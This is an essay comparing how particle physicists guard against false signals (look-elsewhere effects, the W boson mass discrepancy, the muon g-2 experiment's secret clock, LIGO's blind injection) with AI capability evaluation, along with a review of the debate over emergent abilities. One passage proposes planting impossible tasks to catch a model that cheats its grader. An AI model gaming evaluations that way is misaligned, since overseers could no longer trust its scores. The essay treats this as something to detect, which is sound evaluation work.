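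In 2015, the LHCb experiment at CERN discovered pentaquarks that are much heavier than the Θ+ was supposed to be and contain a charm quark and its antiquark. The signal has persisted, and physicists have since found others like it. The negative results of a decade earlier were correct about the Θ+ but gave little evidence about other kinds of pentaquark. Likewise, discrediting a demonstration of an AI ability gives little reason to think that no system could have the ability.

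### The 750 GeV bump and the look-elsewhere calculation

In December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider presented histograms of the combined mass of pairs of photons. Both showed slightly more pairs than expected near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. The excess was 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and 2.6 sigma in CMS. Neither team claimed a discovery. Within a few weeks, theorists had written more than 500 papers to explain the bump. In August 2016, both teams presented more data, and the bump had vanished. The particle physicist Harry Cliff tells the story in an extract from his book *Space Oddities*, published by Lit Hub (2024).

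Taken alone, 3.6 sigma looks convincing, since chance produces an excess that large only about once in 6,300 tries. But the physicists had not picked out 750 GeV in advance, and they would have been just as interested in a bump at 600 or 900 GeV. The look-elsewhere calculation takes this into account. If p is the chance of a fluke in any one place, the chance of no fluke there is 1 − p. The chance of no fluke in any of n independent places is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one fluke is therefore:

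1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to the two excesses and to the threshold for a discovery. The numbers of places are only illustrative.

| Independent places examined | Chance of at least one fluke of 2.6 sigma or more | 3.6 sigma or more | 5 sigma or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.016% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.16% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 15% | 0.03% |
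| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 80% | 0.3% |

A five-sigma result remains unlikely to be a fluke even after 10,000 searches, while a 3.6 sigma fluke is then more likely than not.

Deciding what n should be is harder. Counting the bars of the histogram gives too high a number, because a detector measures masses imprecisely, so neighbouring bars are not independent. Counting within only one histogram may give too low a number. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* points out that a graduate student may worry about flukes anywhere in one analysis, while the leader of a research group has to worry about all the group's analyses. The article recommends that physicists state which definition they used. For an AI laboratory that announces the mathematical problems its model has solved, n would be the number of problems it tried.

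Many physicists were impressed that two experiments had found a bump at the same mass. Suppose each histogram had 100 independent places where a bump could appear. The chance of a fluke as large as ATLAS's somewhere in its histogram would be 1.6%, and the chance of one as large as CMS's at the same mass would be 0.5%. The chance of both would be about 1 in 14,000. But the larger bump could just as well have been in CMS's histogram, which doubles the chance, and the collider's experiments make thousands of measurements and searches. If the two teams had 1,000 pairs of histograms like this, the chance of such a coincidence in at least one pair would be about 14%. The coincidence justified collecting more data, but not believing in the particle.

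Taking more data is an effective way to test for a fluke. The significance of a real signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, so with four times as much data, a real 3.6 sigma excess should reach about 7 sigma. If the excess is a fluke, the new data will on average add nothing to it, but the random variation in the background doubles, so the significance falls to about 1.8 sigma. In 1984, the Crystal Ball experiment in Germany reported another new particle at 4.2 sigma, but the peak also disappeared when the team took more data the following year.

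Cliff thinks the experimenters did nothing wrong, and that if anyone was to blame, it was the theorists. That seems fair, because both teams reported their results with the correct significance and then collected the data that could refute them.

### The W boson mass: a contradiction without a known cause

The W boson carries the weak nuclear force. The standard model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts the boson's mass from other measured quantities as 80,353 MeV, with an uncertainty of 6 MeV. Undiscovered heavy particles could shift the mass slightly, so a discrepancy between the measured and predicted values might be the first sign of them.

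In 2022, the CDF collaboration published a W boson mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, using data from its detector at the Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab in the United States. The value is only 0.1% above the prediction, but the difference of 80.5 MeV is 7.2 sigma, because the combined uncertainty of the measurement and the prediction, √(9.4² + 6²), is about 11 MeV. Chance would almost never produce a difference that significant, even with 10,000 places to look.

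Systematic error is a more plausible explanation, because the W mass is unusually hard to measure at such colliders. *Status of the W boson mass and the future of the electroweak fit* (Bozzi and Schott, 2025) describes the method. Physicists use decays of the W boson into a neutrino and either an electron or a muon. The neutrino escapes from the detector, so they cannot calculate the mass by adding up the energies. Instead they simulate what the detector would record for many possible masses and find the simulation that best matches the data. A change of 10 MeV in the mass alters the simulated distributions by only about one part in a thousand. A tiny error in the energy calibration, or in the theory of how collisions produce W bosons, can therefore shift the measured mass. CDF did check its calibration by measuring the mass of the Z boson, a related particle, and the result agreed with the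 accepted value.

CMS later made a measurement of similar precision, using 117 million events from 2016. Its physicists hid the result from themselves until they had settled their procedures, using software that shifted the mass by a secret random amount of up to 500 MeV in either direction. They also tested the method on the Z boson, which can decay into two muons. They ignored one of the muons, as if it were an escaping neutrino, and measured the Z mass the way they would measure the W mass. The result was within 6 MeV of the accepted value, with an uncertainty of 14 MeV. For the W, the team reported 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), close to the prediction and about 73 MeV below CDF's value.

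| Measurement | W mass (MeV) | Distance from the prediction of 80,353 ± 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Four experiments at LEP, an earlier CERN collider | 80,376 ± 33 | 0.7 sigma |
| D0, the other large Tevatron experiment | 80,375 ± 23 | 0.9 sigma |
| CDF | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 | 7.2 sigma |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 | less than 0.1 sigma |
| ATLAS | 80,360 ± 16 | 0.4 sigma |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 | 0.6 sigma |

New particles can hardly explain this pattern, since they would have shifted the mass in every experiment. The experiments used different assumptions about proton structure and W boson production, so physicists recalculated several of the results with a common set. This increased CDF's uncertainty to 16 MeV and reduced its distance from the prediction to 4.6 sigma. The recalculated value still had less than a 0.5% probability of being consistent with the other collider results.

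Bozzi and Schott also compare CDF's result with the collaboration's earlier one, which used a fifth of the data. After corrections, the earlier value is about 80,400 MeV. The two measurements share most of their systematic errors, so they should agree closely, but a difference this large would arise by chance only a few percent of the time. Most of the difference comes from the decays into muons, which is a clue to where an error might be but does not identify one. Bozzi and Schott conclude that resolving the discrepancy may take new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data.

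They also have reservations about CMS. Its measurement uses only muons and a single quantity, the muon's momentum perpendicular to the beam, which leaves fewer opportunities for cross-checks. They consider it an open question whether the team's way of fitting theoretical uncertainties to the data makes those uncertainties too small. But ATLAS and LHCb found similar values with different detectors and analyses, so CMS is not the only evidence against CDF's value.

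The discrepancy was still unexplained when CMS's paper appeared in Nature in 2026, and the paper called it a "major puzzle". Another way of measuring the mass may eventually help. *The W boson's simplest decay into hadrons* describes CMS's search for W bosons that decay into just three particles made of quarks. A detector can record all three. Nobody has observed this decay yet, and theory predicts that it happens to at most 1 in 100,000 W bosons.

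On current evidence, CDF's result probably contains an unrecognised systematic error. Physicists can conclude this without finding the error, and the current experimental average excludes CDF's value. But until they know the cause, they can't be sure that it affects only CDF.

### What makes a replication independent

Separate teams with separate equipment can still make the same error, so what a replication needs to change depends on what could have gone wrong in the original. Cosmologists needed measurements at another frequency to test BICEP2's claim, and a new telescope at 150 GHz would not have been enough. CERN's ATLAS and CMS detectors record collisions of the same beams but use different technologies, so a weakness in one is less likely to affect the other.

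The analysts should be different as well, because people who repeat their own analysis tend to repeat its assumptions. DAMA/LIBRA, an experiment under the same Italian mountain as OPERA, has reported since 1998 that the rate of flashes in its crystals rises and falls with the seasons, a pattern dark matter might cause. More sensitive experiments have found no such signal. Cliff recounts that in 2020 outside physicists noticed that the team was subtracting the average background once a year, which could itself create a yearly cycle. COSINE-100, a Korean experiment with the same kind of detector, applied this procedure to its own data and produced an artificial yearly signal. More than two decades of consistent results from one team could not rule out this explanation. Whether it fully accounts for DAMA/LIBRA's result is uncertain, because the team has not released the data outsiders would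 need to check.

Analysts also need to commit in advance to publishing whatever they find. Otherwise the published replications will be a biased sample, as they were for the A2 meson. Particle physicists make this easier by calculating an experiment's sensitivity beforehand. If a search would almost certainly have detected the claimed effect, a negative result is informative and worth publishing. Physicists also check that the same analysis can find a signal they already know is there, which they call a standard candle.

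Evaluators of AI systems could adopt both practices. Before the first run, an outside team testing a laboratory's claim could agree with the laboratory to publish the score either way. It could also state in advance how many tasks it needs to distinguish the claimed success rate from the previous model's. If the team then fails to reproduce the ability, it should show that its scaffold and computing budget are good enough for the model to solve comparable tasks that it is already known to solve. Otherwise, the negative result may only reflect poor elicitation.

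## The muon g-2 experiment: hidden results, separate teams and a prediction that moved

The CMS physicists who measured the W mass hid the result from themselves until they had settled their procedures. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of the muon, went further. People outside the team held part of the information needed to reveal the result, and five groups analysed the data separately. For years the result disagreed with theory, eventually by about five sigma, and many physicists hoped that unknown particles were the cause. The disagreement disappeared in 2025 because theorists had revised the prediction, while the measurement had hardly changed.

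### What the experiment measured

A muon behaves like a tiny bar magnet, and physicists describe the magnet's strength with a number called g. If a muon could exist in isolation, its g would be exactly 2. According to quantum theory, though, a muon constantly emits and reabsorbs other particles that vanish too quickly to detect, and these push g slightly above 2. Every kind of particle contributes, including any that nobody has discovered. Physicists work with half of the excess, which they call a:

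a = (g − 2) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00116592

Physicists compare the muon's measured anomaly, the amount by which its g-factor exceeds 2, with the sum of the contributions from all known particles. If the measured value is larger, something unknown may be contributing. Physicists have measured the electron's anomaly about a thousand times more precisely, but in most theories a heavy new particle would affect the muon's about 43,000 times as strongly.

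In 2001, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a larger value of muon g-2 than theory predicted, and the gap later grew to about 3.5 sigma as the calculations improved. To check the result, physicists moved Brookhaven's magnetic ring to Fermilab and recorded new data there from 2018 to 2023. The new experiment reused equipment including the ring, the vacuum chambers and the plates that focus the beam (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*), so it was not fully independent of the old one. However, the detectors and the magnetic field probes were new, and the beam was much purer.

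Muons circle the ring once every 149 ns, and the magnetic field that bends their path also turns their magnetic axis. If g were exactly 2, the axis would turn at the same rate as the direction of travel. Because g is slightly larger, the axis gains a full turn about every 29 laps, or roughly 229,077 times a second. The team can observe this because muons decay into positrons, the antiparticles of electrons, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the axis. Detectors inside the ring record these positrons, and their count rises and falls at that frequency.

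This frequency also depends on the strength of the magnetic field. The team measures the field with probes that record how fast protons turn in it, about 61.79 million times a second. The result follows from the ratio of the two frequencies:

a = (muon frequency ÷ proton frequency) × 0.31449

With the values from the largest of the final datasets, the calculation is (229,077.5 ÷ 61,790,920) × 0.31449 = 0.0011659, where 0.31449 combines constants known from other experiments. The difficulty is in the later decimal places, because the gap between experiment and theory was only about two parts per million of a.

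### A secret clock and five groups

Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration hid the result by setting the master clock of the detectors' electronics to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, instead of the nominal 40 MHz. That range is 50 parts per million wide, more than 20 times the discrepancy with theory that the experiment was testing. The team could inspect all its data and look for problems, but without the clock's exact frequency it could not calculate the final answer or tell whether it agreed with theory. A second clock, also secret, let the team check that the first was stable.

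*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a second layer of secrecy in the final analysis. Five groups each worked out the muon frequency with their own unknown offset added, so they could not steer towards each other's answers. After they had completed their analyses and other physicists had reviewed them, the groups switched to a common offset, still unknown, and compared results. The team learned the true clock frequency only after it had frozen every part of the analysis.

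Four of the five groups reconstructed individual positrons, using three different programs, and the fifth used the total energy in each detector. Together they produced 20 estimates of the frequency. The team averaged the seven most precise and kept the other 13 as cross-checks. Because the groups used nearly the same data, their estimates should have differed by much less than the statistical error. The team resampled the data 200 times to measure how far the methods would differ by chance, and the actual differences were no larger than expected.

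The comparison still exposed small faults in two of the seven analyses. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that the groups found one of these faults by exchanging data and changing one group's procedure step by step into another's until they saw where the results diverged. One group's program was adjusting a reference frequency that it should have kept fixed. The repair changed that group's result by only a few parts per billion (ppb), so nobody would have found the fault by checking whether the answer looked reasonable.

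While preparing the final result, the team found three errors in its previous publications that the groups had missed. One was a wrong sign in a correction, and the other two came from a slow change in the detectors' sensitivity and an incomplete model of a stray magnetic field. All three happened to shift the result in the same direction, by a total of 50 ppb for the data published in 2021 and 98 ppb for the additional data published in 2023. The larger shift was about half of the uncertainty stated in 2023. The team settled these changes before it unblinded the final data, so it could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

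One of the final datasets, labelled 6K, also looked odd. The team checked the experimental conditions and found nothing wrong, and the next dataset looked normal. The team kept 6K, although including it moved the final result by 24 ppb. Excluding data because they looked odd would have given the team the same freedom that probably misled the physicists searching for pentaquarks.

### The error table

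The team published an error budget for the 2020 to 2023 data. In the table below, a plus sign means the correction increases *a*.

| Source of error | Correction (ppb) | Remaining uncertainty (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of positrons (statistical) | | 114 |
| Extracting the muon frequency from the counts | | 30 |
| Electric fields that focus the beam | +347 | 27 |
| Vertical motion of the muons | +175 | 9 |
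| Movement of the beam during storage | −33 | 15 |
| Slower muons decaying sooner | +26 | 27 |
| Muons lost from the ring | 0 | 2 |
| Mapping and tracking the magnetic field | | 34 |
| Calibrating the field probes | | 34 |
| Stray field from the magnets that steer muons into orbit | +37 | 22 |
| Stray field from vibrating plates | +21 | 20 |
| Constants from other experiments | | 22 |
| Total | +572 | 139 |

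The listed corrections add up to 573 because of rounding. Independent errors partly cancel, so physicists combine the uncertainties by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. The systematic errors combine to 76 ppb, and the total uncertainty is √(114² + 76² + 22²) = 139 ppb. Combining these data with the experiment's earlier results reduces the uncertainty to 127 ppb.

The corrections are four times as large as the final uncertainty, so leaving them out would have produced a wrong answer with a convincingly small error bar. The secret clock mattered because each correction involves judgement about models and simulations, and a team that knew the answer might have been more critical of corrections that moved it in an unwelcome direction.

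Two entries cover effects the team had not anticipated. In the first year of data, 2 of 32 high-voltage resistors were faulty, which made the beam drift while the muons were in the ring. While studying this drift, the team discovered that the average angle of the muons' magnetic axes depends on where in the ring they decay, so any movement of the beam biases the frequency. A small correction was still necessary after the repair. The team also discovered that the plates that focus the beam vibrate when switched on, which disturbs the magnetic field.

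An uncertainty in such a table can also grow. When the team compared its calibration of the field probes with a different kind of magnetometer, based on helium, the two differed by 1.7 sigma. Comparisons with probes from a Japanese experiment were also inconsistent at first. The 1.7 sigma difference could easily be chance, but the team added 25 ppb of uncertainty to its calibration anyway.

Removing every systematic error would reduce the uncertainty only from 139 to about 116 ppb, because the number of positrons is the main limit. Evaluators could likewise use an error budget for an AI score, such as a time horizon, to see whether more tasks or better tasks would help more. But the budget can include only the errors that people have thought of. The strongest evidence against a large unlisted error at Fermilab is that Brookhaven found nearly the same value with different detectors and a different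 beam. A fault in the shared ring or the shared method could still affect both results. An experiment under preparation at J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan, will use a largely different method, although it will at first be about three times less precise.

### Why the gap closed

Fermilab's first result, in April 2021, confirmed the Brookhaven value. Physicists compared it with the prediction that a large group of theorists had published in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020). The group revised its prediction in an update with the same title (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how far each value exceeds 0.00116591, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The measured values are averages that include Brookhaven's.

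| Comparison | Measured | Predicted | Gap | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 measurement, 2020 prediction | 1,061 ± 41 | 810 ± 43 | 251 ± 59 | 4.2 sigma |
| 2025 measurement, 2020 prediction | 1,071.5 ± 14.5 | 810 ± 43 | 262 ± 45 | 5.8 sigma |
| 2025 measurement, 2025 prediction | 1,071.5 ± 14.5 | 1,033 ± 62 | 38 ± 63 | 0.6 sigma |

If theorists had kept the old prediction, the final measurement would have passed the five-sigma threshold for a discovery. The measured value moved by about a quarter of its stated uncertainty between 2021 and 2025, while the prediction moved by five times its own. The prediction's uncertainty also grew, but this explains little of the change, because the gap would still be about 4 sigma with the old prediction and the new uncertainty.

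Nearly all the difficulty comes from one part of the prediction. A muon can emit a photon that briefly turns into quarks, which interact through the strong force. This contributes only about 0.006% of a, but the usual methods of calculation do not work for the strong force at low energies, so theorists use two alternatives.

The 2020 prediction used experimental data. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they sometimes produce particles made of quarks, mostly pairs of pions. An exact formula converts the rate at which this happens, measured at many energies, into the contribution to a. The method needs no simulation of the strong force, but any error in the measured rates carries over into the prediction.

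The 2025 prediction used lattice calculations, in which theorists divide space and time into a grid and simulate the strong force on it with supercomputers. For a long time the results were too imprecise to be useful. Then a European collaboration called BMW, after Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal, published a more precise calculation on the same day as Fermilab's first result. It was close to the measured value, so there was already a serious reason to doubt the earlier prediction. Other groups later obtained matching results with similar calculations.

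The experimental data also became less consistent. In 2023, a team using the CMD-3 detector at a collider in Novosibirsk published a rate of pion production well above earlier measurements, including those by the detector's predecessor. Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific reason to discard any of the conflicting datasets and concluded that averaging them would not be meaningful. They therefore based this part of the prediction on lattice calculations alone. The 2020 group had noticed milder conflicts among the data and enlarged its uncertainty to allow for them, but by far too little.

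Hackaday's *Muon magnetic moment matches model making major malaise* (2026) reports a further lattice calculation, published in Nature, that leaves a gap of only 0.5 sigma between prediction and measurement. The muon anomaly probably arose because a sound measurement was compared with a faulty prediction. A benchmark score can likewise look extraordinary because forecasters relied on an outdated trend.

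But nobody has explained why the pion measurements disagree. In Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up*, the physicist Alex Keshavarzi says that four decades of measurements, by different people using different experiments, conflict with the new rate. Physicists have searched the CMD-3 analysis for errors and found none. Preliminary data from another detector at the same collider seem to support the new rate, while a 2023 analysis of data from the BaBar experiment in California agrees with the older one. New measurements at the Belle II experiment in Japan may help. Physicists are also designing an experiment at CERN, called MUonE, that would determine the contribution in a third way, by scattering muons off electrons.

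Until this is settled, a small effect from new particles remains possible. The measurement is now about four times as precise as the prediction, so a real discrepancy of a few hundred ppb would fall within the prediction's uncertainty.

### Other ways to hide a result

Adding a secret offset works well when an experiment measures a single number. Physicists who search for a rare event often use a hidden signal box instead. They decide in advance where the signal should appear, for example within a range of masses, and hide the events there. They choose their cuts using simulated signals and estimate the background from the events on either side of the box before they open it.

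A recent example comes from LHCb, the experiment that discovered the heavier pentaquarks. Its physicists were looking for a decay that happens to about one in ten billion B mesons, a type of particle, as Feldman (2026) reports in *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion B-meson decay*. They kept the relevant part of the data hidden for months and estimated that they had about a 30% chance of success. When they revealed it in September 2026, the significance was 3.0 sigma, just enough to count as evidence. In Highfield's *How Science Works* (2026), Harry Cliff, who co-led the analysis, recalls wondering whether the figure was really 3.0 or 2.999. A team that could still have changed its data-selection cuts would have been tempted to adjust them to raise the significance.

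Physicists can also develop an analysis on a small part of the data and then apply it, unchanged, to the rest. At IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice, they often use a tenth of the data to develop the analysis. They can look at that tenth as much as they like, which makes it easier to notice unexpected problems. But they usually have to leave it out of the final result, and a problem too rare to appear in it may surprise them later.

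Planting a fake signal is another way to test a team. LIGO, an observatory in the United States, looks for gravitational waves by measuring tiny movements of mirrors. In September 2010, its detectors and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded what looked like two collapsed stars spiralling into each other. The physicists knew that a few colleagues might plant a signal, but not when. They estimated that noise would imitate such a signal only about once in 7,000 years, and they spent months analysing it and preparing a paper. In March 2011, they opened an envelope at a collaboration meeting and learned that their colleagues had added the signal by moving the mirrors.

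This blind injection showed that the team could find a real signal and would examine it properly, which hiding a number cannot show. It also made LIGO's negative results more credible, at least for signals like the planted one. An AI evaluator could do something similar by planting a few tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. If a model passes them, either the grader is faulty or the model has found a way to cheat.

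### What blinding cannot do

Blinding did not reveal OPERA's loose cable or prevent the wrong sign in the muon team's earlier correction, because neither fault came from anyone's preference for a particular result. Even a perfect blind analysis of the muon data would have produced a false anomaly when compared with the 2020 prediction.

Hiding results also works poorly in open-ended searches. A physicist who does not know what to look for cannot decide what to hide, and many discoveries began when someone noticed an odd feature in data that nobody had planned to examine. Evaluators exploring a new AI model are often in this position. They can explore freely at first, but should then write down the ability they think they have found and test it on new tasks with a fixed scoring rule.

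A team may also discover a mistake after it has seen the answer. It should correct an obvious error, but the correction is no longer blind. In *Blind analysis*, a 2015 Nature article, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend that researchers label any such later work "post-blind" so that readers can judge it more cautiously.

MacCoun and Perlmutter argue mainly that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should use blind analysis much more than they do. Researchers in every field have to make decisions about outliers, exclusions and statistical models, and they tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it seems right. Even if every mistake they correct is real, the mistakes that remain will tend to favour what they expected. Hiding the result removes this bias, because researchers cannot tell which mistakes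 help their hypothesis.

Blinding can be simple. A program can add random noise or a hidden offset to the data, or swap the group labels so that an analyst in a drug trial does not know which patients received the drug. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, also limits their freedom to change the analysis. But real data often contain problems the researchers did not foresee, and blinding lets them adapt without knowing how each decision affects the answer. Evaluators of AI can also hide labels, for example by not telling expert graders whether a model or a person wrote each research report.

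## Emergent abilities: when a sudden jump comes from the metric

The muon anomaly probably came from a faulty prediction. In 2022, AI researchers described an apparent class of anomalies in which language models failed almost completely at some tasks until they reached a certain size, then suddenly succeeded. A year later, a Stanford team argued that the scoring had created many of these jumps. Later work supports that explanation for some abilities but has also found abrupt gains that remain under smoother scoring.

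Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testing a small model gives no warning about the next, larger one.

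Another of their examples shows how a claim of inability can turn out wrong. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

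### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simple explanation. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law:

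loss = (N ÷ c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. But an exact-match metric gives credit only if every token is right. For an answer of L tokens, and assuming that errors are independent:

chance of a correct answer = (chance of a correct token)^L

The table applies this to a ten-token answer.

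| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right out of 10 | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds an average of three correct tokens to a ten-token answer, but raises the exact-match score by only 11 percentage points. A further rise to 0.95 adds half as many correct tokens and raises the score by 49 points. This calculation treats token errors as independent, which the Stanford team acknowledged they are not, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

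Small tests and gaps between model sizes make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to lack the ability entirely. The two largest GPT-3 models available to the Stanford team had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement between those sizes, however gradual, would look like a single step.

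Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. The model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so with two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training, who jumps a little higher each week but goes quickly from hitting a one-metre hurdle to clearing it.

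Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance.

### Three tests of the explanation

The Stanford team first gave GPT-3 models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the scores jumped for answers of four or five digits. The team then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. The jump became a steady improvement, and only the metric could have caused the difference because nothing else had changed. With more test questions, the team found that even the smallest models gave exactly correct answers more often than chance.

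The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share is informative because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, not just with those two metrics. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

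For the third test, the team deliberately created jumps in image models, where it knew of no earlier reports of them. It trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. It got similar results when it required networks to correctly classify every image in a set of up to five. The COSINE-100 physicists had tested DAMA/LIBRA's procedure in the same way.

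The look-elsewhere effect also applied. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families allow up to 88,000 combinations, and some would produce a striking curve by chance.

These tests show that a metric can create a jump, and that it probably did so in many of the reported cases. Some jumps may still be real, and the team explicitly declined to claim otherwise.

### Jumps that matter anyway, and jumps that survive

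In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people care about exact match for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the opposite intuition, that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. The right metric depends on the purpose, since a forecaster can use partial credit to see that a model is getting closer, while a user needs exact match to judge whether to rely on it.

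The difference is especially large for agents. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. The second agent is only slightly better at each step, but far more useful or dangerous. Windows on Theory adds that before anyone has solved a complex task, people may not know what its steps are, so they have no smooth curve to follow.

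Some jumps survive a change of metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same text and tested them, including versions saved partway through training, on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at chance until its loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, fell to about 2.2. Scores then began to improve. The threshold was the same for models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, so it depended on loss and not on size. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

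Smooth metrics can mislead too. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the subject. Du and colleagues also warn that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

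The most serious objection, raised by the computer scientist Tianshi Li in Quanta Magazine, is that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. The three Stanford researchers later studied this problem with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which examined five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer closely tracked training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, this was true of only about 40%. The Brier score tracked compute no better, and accuracy tracked it even less well.

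Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, yet it now chooses the wrong one. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities to anticipate this.

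Such irregularity is common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. A commonsense benchmark with an erratic curve in one study had a clean trend in another, so the pattern can also depend on the experimental setup. Some tasks may have shown no trend only because the range of models was too narrow.

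Poorly trained small models can hide a trend as well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the loss of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. It found no usable trend with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but predicted the loss accurately with 256. A larger model's performance may therefore be surprising only because the small models used for the extrapolation were badly tuned.

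### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most published curves show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

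The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but scores could still jump in a series with only one network at each size. Suppose successful networks score 90%, failed ones score zero, and the share that succeed rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes. The average score then rises from 18% to 45% to 72%. But someone who trains one network at each size will see only scores of zero or 90%, and will probably conclude that the ability appeared at a particular size.

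The split remained when the team used a continuous measure, the network's largest loss on any token of the answer, so it was not an artifact of exact-match scoring. Some networks also succeeded at smaller sizes than the typical network did. An ability might therefore appear, by luck, at a smaller size than a curve based on single runs suggests.

The team could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so it partly reset two small ones and retrained each with 80 seeds. When exam questions made up a tenth of the training text, the smaller model's runs again split into two groups, while the larger model's runs consistently scored around chance or better. But the lower group scored near zero because its runs failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, so the split mainly reflected whether a run had learned the test's format. Format might also explain part of the threshold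 that Du and colleagues found, but probably not all of it, because their models improved steadily on a reading test with a similar format.

This adds a source of uncertainty that ordinary error bars on a benchmark score leave out. Testing a model on more questions, or more times on each question, measures that model more precisely, but it can't show how another training run would have turned out. It is unknown whether the largest models vary as much from one training run to another.

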